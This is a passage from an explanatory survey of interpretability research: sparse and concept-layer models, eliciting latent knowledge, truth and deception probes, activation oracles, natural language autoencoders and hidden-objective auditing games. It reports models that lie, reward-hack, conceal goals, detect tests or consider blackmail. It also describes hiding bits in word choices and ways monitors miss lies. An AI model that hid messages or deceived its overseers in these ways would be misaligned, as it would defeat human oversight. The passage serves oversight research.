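Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce that orderly structure in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The small circuit for closing quotation marks, described earlier, comes from this work. They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

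The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a second program froze parts of the network at their average activation and searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with seven parts and four connections, determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. Some of the parts detect opening brackets, and an attention step averages their signal over all the text so far. A later attention step checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among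 100 give 0.02. The researchers predicted that very long lists would cause the full model to make mistakes, and they did. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At the lower figure, a training run that takes three months would take 25 years on the same hardware. This is partly because the fastest circuits on AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights leave most of each block unused. Better software would help, but they argue that even on a chip designed for them, sparse models couldn't match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

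OpenAI reports that larger sparse models offer a better balance of capability and readability, but its team has had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's post about the work (2025), asked how the method would reach the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than a few neurons.

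Even a sparse model is mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted weights one at a time and had an AI describe where each deletion changed the model's predictions. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its description also held for new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's model passed this test. In a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but these descriptions cover only when a weight matters and don't fully explain what it does.

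The method researchers use to extract circuits also has a problem. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. If deleting enough of a network can create a circuit for a nonsense task, finding a circuit is weak evidence that the network was using it.

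Drori blames the extraction method rather than sparse training. The bracket circuit withstands this criticism better than most circuits because it correctly predicted an unexpected failure in the full model.

Other researchers skip training and write the weights directly. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) tests a model's transparency by checking whether it can be rebuilt from a 200-word description. Rebuilt models were perfect on algorithmic tasks and lost about 1.4 points of accuracy on language tasks. This is an admirably strict test of understanding, but a model that can be described in 200 words is much simpler than Llama.

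### Passing predictions through named concepts

A cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and makes one layer readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and had an AI label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Near the end of the network, a special layer rewrites the activations h as a sum:

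h = k + u + ε

Here k combines up to 32 named concepts, u combines up to 128 that the model developed for itself and nobody has named, and ε is whatever remains. The model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights W_y, so the score splits exactly into three parts:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

If "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 2.1 to the score for "olive", removing the concept from the sum lowers the score by 2.1. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this, because researchers fit it to a model that computes its outputs without it.

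Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the model's predictions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 88%, even though named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total. Names can also be incomplete. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, which an overseer who trusted the label would miss. The layers that decide which concepts are present remain opaque, and the team says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

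The team measured the concept layer's overhead by training small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They describe the overhead as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. The layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling, and it would be under 1% of a frontier model. Prediction loss also fell slightly faster with the layer than without it. The team acknowledges that some of this is an artefact, because the concept library handicaps the smallest models and so makes later progress look steeper.

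The evidence at full size is harder to interpret. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on another set, while the best three of five other models score between 51.7% and 55.4%. Those models used more computing power, and Steerling's main training run included little mathematics or code, so the concept layer may not be the reason for the gap. Comparing Steerling with an identical model trained on the same data without the layer would show whether the layer lowers its scores.

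A smaller experiment suggests that making even this single layer completely readable would reduce performance further. When the team removed ε, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts, the model's performance dropped enough that they restored ε. An overseer therefore gets an exact breakdown of each prediction into three parts, but two of them have no names.

### Readable only at checkpoints

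In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that one readable layer is not enough, because it can show that something has gone wrong without showing which earlier step caused it. Yang proposes "generative interpretability", which requires a model to expose several checkpoints while it works. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate tool to decode it, and changing its value must change the computation that follows.

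Yang's example is a model that handles refund requests. Suppose it is about to return $400 for a $40 kettle. A checkpoint for the refund amount would let the company stop the payment. Another for the purchase price would also let the company see whether the model misread the receipt or misapplied the refund policy. Neural networks would do the work between checkpoints, and nobody would need to read them.

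Yang thinks a fully readable model would have to give up superposition and would lose too much capacity as a result, so he doesn't ask for one. His argument would be somewhat weaker if Cammarata is right that neurons in ordinary models are already mostly readable.

Nobody has built a general model of this kind, so its size and cost are unknown. Existing systems with readable steps mostly handle one narrow task. Handling refunds involves obvious checkpoints, but a general-purpose model would need checkpoints for everything people ask about. Yang points to Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s, as a sign of how hard it is to write such a broad vocabulary by hand. He hopes to merge existing symbolic systems instead.

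### A readable system made of opaque parts

Developers can already get something like checkpoints by dividing a job among ordinary language models that send one another text. One model could summarise a customer's emails, a second could propose a refund, and a third could compare the proposal with company policy. An employee could read each message, correct it and rerun the next step. The company would pay to generate the extra text, but it wouldn't need to train a new kind of model.

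This arrangement lets the overseer control what information each part receives. If the second model is given only the summary, a detail that the first model left out can't affect the refund. But the arrangement gives her much less insight into how the second model chose the amount, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Messages can also carry hidden information. A choice between "big" and "large" can convey one bit, so a summary with 100 such choices could carry 100 bits, enough for a twelve-character password, and still read normally. If a private code helped the models score well, training could in principle produce one. To guard against this, a company could have another model reword every message, or allow only a form with fields for the item, price and refund. The form would leave little room for a code, but it would also keep the models from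 reporting anything outside those fields, such as that the kettle caught fire.

Some newer systems do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) tests such agents with up to 14 billion weights. These lists can hold much more information than words. One token from Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while the model's 16,384 activations for that token take up about 262,000 bits at ordinary precision. The paper reports that the steps taken in numbers are still readable, measured by how closely each list matches the list for the nearest word. That is somewhat reassuring, but two lists can both be close to "refund" and still differ in thousands of small ways, any of which might affect the next step.

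### Would a developer pay?

| Design | Largest model | What people could read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for a few simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion weights | What each concept added to a prediction | 4% of the weights; effect on ability at this size unclear |
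| Checkpoints (Yang) | No general model yet | Values at chosen steps | Unknown |

These computing requirements are easier to compare as delays. Suppose a developer's computing power for training grows fourfold each year. A design that needs 100 times as much would put the company 3.3 years behind its rivals, one that needs 1,000 times as much would put it five years behind, and one that needs 10% more would put it about 25 days behind. No company in a close race would accept a delay of years, but 25 days seems acceptable if customers or regulators valued a readable model.

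Rudin blames the popularity of black boxes partly on profit, since a company can't charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. This matters less for language models, because a developer could keep a readable model's weights private and sell access to it, as companies do now. But language models do share another problem she describes, which is that a company often doesn't suffer when a flawed model it sells is wrong, so it has little reason to pay to make its models readable.

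Regulation could change that. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone who deploys a black box must first prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. For frontier language models, the first rule would currently ban nothing, because no readable model performs nearly as well, while the second would ban almost all of them, because nobody could supply the proof. Rudin's milder alternative, which would make companies report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task, looks more useful here because it would produce the comparison that Steerling lacks.

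Readability might also offset its drawbacks by making models easier to fix. On the New York grid project, interpretable results helped Rudin's team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting them improved performance significantly, while switching algorithms had changed it by 1% at most. In a smaller example from language models, reading OpenAI's bracket circuit in a sparse model revealed a weakness that ordinary models shared.

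Steerling's own history is less encouraging. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall midway through training and eventually dropped about a quarter from its peak. By comparing the test scores with the training schedule, the team traced the problem to the schedule, which hid too much of the text. Developers of an opaque model could have done the same. The concept measurements did expose another fault, an overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but only a model with a concept layer could have that fault.

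The layer also lets people strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. This worked badly at first, and adjusting about a third of the concepts tested had no effect. After extra training, the method scored 1.148 out of 2 on a test that combined control with the quality of the text. Describing the concept in a prompt had scored 1.156 before that training.

Readable designs also have to compete with methods for reading ordinary models. Anthropic exposed Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour by subtracting one direction from its activations, without redesigning the model or giving up any of its ability. A developer deciding whether to spend even 25 days on a concept layer would want to know what the layer could catch that this simpler method would miss.

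## What a belief inside a model would be, and how researchers look for one

A new method would be most useful for catching a model whose reports contradict its internal knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, illustrates this problem with the example of a guarded vault.

An AI protects a diamond by operating machinery in sequences too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to forecast what the camera will show next. The owner can judge the forecast even though she can't judge the plan, so the AI looks for plans whose forecasts she would like. But the footage would also look fine if the plan let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor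 must in some way represent the tampering, so the information the owner needs is somewhere inside the AI.

She could train a further part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal workings. Her training examples would be cases simple enough for people to know what happened. Christiano and his co-authors point out that at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on them:

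| Reporter | How it answers "Is the diamond there?" | Cases people understand | A theft the camera hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Translates what the predictor represents | Right | "No" |
| Human simulator | Works out what a person would conclude from the footage | Right | "Yes" |

Because the translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, the penalty doesn't favour either one. Mistakes by the people who supply the answers would make it favour a simulator that copied those mistakes. If they mislabelled 100 of 10,000 cases, the translator would be penalised on all 100 and the simulator on none.

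One proposed remedy is to have a person stage thefts that would fool other people and then supply the true answers. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent and misses tricks that only the AI could invent.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible counterexample. They didn't show that real training produces human simulators, and they were unsure which reporter gradient descent would find. But the example shows why an auditor can't simply ask a model whether the diamond is safe. She would hear "yes" both from an honest model when the diamond is safe and from a human simulator when it has been stolen. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know what the model represents as true.

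### Four conditions for a belief

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because training only teaches them to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things because that helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

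An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. This doesn't work on a model, which can't spend the dollar and may have no preference for getting it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to different degrees.

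The first is accuracy. The answers researchers decode from the state should mostly be right on questions the model ought to know about, such as whether Paris is in France. Otherwise, the state would not help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is a weak test by itself because researchers can only score answers to settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A state that tracked whether most Westerners believe a claim, or whether the claim is easy to verify online, would score nearly as well.

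Coherence requires the decoded answers to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording the sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one. Again, decoded answers that track "most Westerners believe it" instead of the model's own belief could do fairly well on this test.

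Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a method tested on geography can be trusted on medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity in models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between plain and negated sentences. A model could track the truth while representing it differently for different kinds of sentences, but an auditor would find such a model much harder to read.

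The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", and it recommends a newspaper instead, the state was probably functioning as a belief. Use is harder to test in general, because what someone does with a belief depends on what she wants. True beliefs help an honest adviser give good advice, but they also help a swindler deceive people.

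In the vault example, use is the most important condition because the others do little to distinguish the AI's own belief from its representation of what a person would conclude. That representation is accurate on every question people can check, about as coherent as people are, and available for every subject. A researcher can test for use by finding a state that seems to mean "someone has tampered with the camera" and reversing it. If the predictor then forecasts different footage, it was using that state to predict what would happen. If only the reporter's answers change, the state more likely represents what a person would conclude.

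### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Many philosophers would say that looking inside is unnecessary. They hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming it has that belief, suitable desires and some rationality. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for decisions. One might tell the model to order a kidney test if the probability of disease exceeded 20%. Another might say that missing a case was four times as bad as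 a needless test, and a third might offer a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. All three should lead to the same decision, since such a bet is worth taking when

4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/5

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability of answering "yes" to decision j was

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

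and βⱼ had to be positive, so that a higher z always made "yes" more likely. If z is 0.15, a model that follows instructions will mostly order the test when its threshold is 5% or 10%, and mostly decline when it is 20% or 33%. Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's and β's from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from a model's answers to one group of questions and used it to predict the rest.

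For the most capable models, given one case where the model said "yes" and another where it said "no", the prediction ranked them correctly about 80–95% of the time. It remained accurate for the best models when neither the subject nor the way of framing the decision had appeared in the fitting data. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some were reluctant to act when the same decision was presented as a bet.

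For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full procedure, which is encouraging for anyone trying to learn what a cooperative model thinks. It is less clear whether the measured belief belongs to the model in general or only to a particular conversation. When two of the models reasoned about a case several times before giving a probability, the particular reasoning they wrote accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. An auditor who opens a new conversation may therefore measure a different belief from the one that guided the conversation she is investigating.

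Wilder also worked on an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the first group, and the first group turns out to be ill more often. The model must have had some information that its stated probability left out. The study also tested whether a higher stated probability moved the model's choices in a consistent direction.

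Yamin and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four medical tasks. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first test, but most of the failures were modest. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed.

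They also proved that, without assumptions about the model's goals, behaviour of this kind can show only that the model passes both tests. A model that lied consistently enough would therefore pass. For example, a model could divide its actual estimate by ten, report the result and make every decision as if that result were true. Its decisions would reveal nothing beyond its reports, and they would move in the right direction.

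An auditor worries that a model will behave differently once nobody is checking. If the model always acts as if the risk were 6%, she could use an internal estimate of 60% to anticipate such a change. A philosopher who defines beliefs by behaviour could still say that the model believes the risk is 6%, and that may be right as a matter of definition.

### Training a probe

The simplest way to look for such an estimate is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on a few thousand statements that they know to be true or false, and save the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. The probe computes

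p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w is a list of weights, one per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. With two activations, w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b by gradient descent to reduce

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The model itself doesn't change. The probe never sees the statement either, so it has to rely on whatever the activations contain.

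Training a linear probe takes little compute and often works, as with the probe that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. But a probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because with Llama's 16,384 activations per token as inputs, it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 16,385 statements. Researchers have to test it on statements that weren't in its training data, preferably of a different kind.

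In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did impressively well on new statements of the same kind. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. The probes had found something other than truth, possibly whether a sentence sounded familiar or whether its words usually go together.

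Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but they can't list every property that might correlate with truth. If most of the false statements are about medicine, a probe can do well by detecting the topic. If people wrote the labels, "what people say" fits them at least as well as "what is true", which is the same advantage the human simulator has. Even if a probe finds truth, researchers still have to test whether the model uses it by changing the activations along w and seeing whether the model's answers change, as Marks and Tegmark did.

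Other probes are trained to detect deception directly. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained probes on examples such as responses Llama 3.3 70B gave when told to be honest or to deceive. They then tried the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. A randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary conversations raised an alarm, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still did not consider this a robust defence.

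Later tests support their caution. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues collected about 73,000 honest and dishonest responses from four open models, including lies told for different reasons and about different things. The existing detectors they tried, some of which used activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did especially badly when the transcript alone wasn't enough to reveal the lie, which is when an auditor most needs to look inside the model.

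### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a company's monitoring probe does as well as Apollo's, catching 95% of deceptive responses and raising an alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

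More than 99% of the alarms would be false, even though the probe classifies 99% of responses correctly. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 honest responses. Showing with 95% confidence that a probe achieves this rate would take about 31,500 honest responses without an alarm.

The probe could still be useful. It reduces a million responses to about 10,000, among which deception is nearly a hundred times more common. If a second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, nearly half of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive. But, as with hidden goals, two checks may share their mistakes. Probes trained on the same examples could both wrongly flag short stories about liars.

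The same probe that is nearly useless for accusing a model of lying in everyday use may be quite good evidence once something else has raised suspicion. If an auditor already has reason to think that 10% of a model's responses on some topic are deceptive, about 91% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

### Looking for truth without labels

If labels teach a probe what people think, one solution is to train it without any. Collin Burns and colleagues did this in 2022 with contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "no" (x⁻). Exactly one of them is true, whether or not anyone knows which. They then trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that behave accordingly:

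loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term favors confident answers. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.0025. Answers of 0.9 and 0.8, which call both statements likely, have a loss of 1.13. Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

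Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers, as an auditor would hope of a method that reads beliefs rather than statements.

The loss, however, is a version of the coherence condition and nothing more, and plenty of things besides truth are coherent. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in 2023 with a very short argument. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let g be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with

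p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g

has a loss of exactly zero. The search can't prefer truth to animals, unless truth happens to be easier to find in the activations.

The proof doesn't rule out that truth is usually easier to find, so they also ran experiments. When they added a random word, either "banana" or "shed", to the end of each example, the probes often learned to detect which word had been added. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to learn her opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly found that the method failed when they reworded sentences with negations.

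These failures show that the search finds the most prominent thing that comes in consistent pairs, which can easily be someone else's view. The models may still have had beliefs that the search missed. In the vault example, the owner's view might be very prominent, since the AI chooses its plans to please her.

### Decoders that answer in words

A probe tests for one thing, which the researcher has to choose in advance. With LatentQA, a method from 2024, researchers instead train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such decoders on a much wider range of tasks.

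An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the copy's second layer, the program adds a saved activation v to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This scaling makes the added part as long as h, so that it is neither too small to have an effect nor so large that it overwhelms everything else. The copy then learns from about a million examples. These are questions about the hidden instructions in a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the researcher saved the activations. Training takes about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

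Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In the hardest of these tests, a model gave hints about a word it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any such model, so this is impressive generalisation. But most of its answers were wrong, and nothing in its output showed when it was guessing.

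Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle can also be right just by reconstructing that text and answering as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. If a model writes that it is sure the diamond is safe, an oracle that only recovers this sentence will report that the model believes the diamond is safe.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think the LatentQA training questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. They had an AI split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. An oracle given only the first half's activations then had to use information in them about what the model would do next. With this and other changes, the oracle gave more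 specific answers and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal. Oracles they trained for particular tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

They also found ways to get more reliable information from an oracle's answers. On a test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But ranking cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" put a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. On the secret-word task, one version was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers for each case and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only about a fifth of cases had that much agreement.

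Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. The best method was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. StateWitness, a decoder described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), does something similar for deception by measuring how strongly it favors one of two fixed answers. Scoring a fixed set of answers helps an auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving her. But she can't list every goal a model might be hiding. If the true goal isn't on her list, she can at best learn from the scores which wrong answer is closest.

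A "no" from an oracle is also weak evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

### Describing activations without a question

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, and nobody knows what a model secretly believes. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, the decoder that turns activations into sentences, doesn't need such answers. It consists of two copies of a model. The first turns an activation h into a short description z, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards both for reducing

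‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points lowered this figure only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be communicating in a private code.

Researchers don't ask the decoder leading questions, so it has less to base a false answer on. When they ask an oracle whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the question itself can suggest the answer, whereas a decoder's unprompted mention of Russian must have another source.

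The strongest evidence that the descriptions sometimes capture beliefs comes from editing them. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its hidden instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the decoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed what Claude took to be true about its situation, which comes close to meeting the use condition. A similar edit to a rhyme that Claude was planning, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

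It is harder to establish whether Claude believes it is being tested, because nobody can look up the right answer. So the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the decoder's descriptions changed too. They examined 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of responses from real coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen actual tests, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its written output. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests they tried.

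That is good evidence that the decoder detects something related to the belief, but the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude holds it. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the decoder registered suspicion less often than Claude voiced it, probably because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a long response.

### Good reconstruction, bad description

The decoder also makes things up. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, when the decoder described the text Opus 4.6 was reading, 64% of its claims about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about a particular person or thing and 24% of those about details. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what Claude was thinking in the same way, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to be more accurate.

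An experiment in the same post makes this look worse. Before the main stage of training, both copies normally practise on descriptions that Claude writes by guessing from the text. The experimenters, using a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, asked Claude for false descriptions instead. After training, the resulting decoder captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a decoder that started from honest guesses, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normally trained decoder, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage.

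Part of the explanation may be that nearly all the descriptions, including the false ones, correctly quoted the last word of the text, which helps a great deal in rebuilding the activation. Training did remove useless material, including almost all mentions of ancient Carthage when Claude had worked a love of the city into its descriptions. But a falsehood that varies with the text can still help the second copy identify the activation.

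Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method, because training tests only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the right activation. A description can do that without being correct, just as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out the tallest man in a village. They seem right about what training rewards, but the descriptions may still sometimes be accurate. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" would be hard to explain if the descriptions were unrelated to what Claude represented. The small-model result may also overstate the problem, since Anthropic's decoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate about the text even though it rebuilt the activations less well.

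Researchers are trying to change the reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines whether a richer measure of reconstruction can reward information that the usual one misses. Another possible check is to compare different decoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* finds that AI monitors identified the true account of a model's situation somewhat more often when given an autoencoder's description than when given an oracle's answer, though one task showed no difference. The two decoders' answers to the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts. Each decoder may capture different information in the activation, but at least some of the difference is probably made up.

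For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and look for other evidence before believing them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on, from very slight cues, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

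## What happens when investigators audit a model's beliefs and goals

When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's researchers could check the decoder's explanation by searching the training data. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal often has nothing like this to search. If her methods find nothing, she can't tell whether the model is harmless or the methods are bad. Researchers therefore practise on models whose hidden goals or habits they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have such a goal or habit, and another team, which doesn't know what the first one did, tries to find it.

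In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, described in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

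So people can find a hidden goal in a language model without knowing in advance what it is. But four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often audits succeed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same players can't repeat a game because they already know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which starts each game with no information from earlier ones. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are only habits, such as flattering the user, while others are more like goals or loyalties, such as making users emotionally attached or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions.

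They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models then behaved the same way when prompted as PRISM-4.

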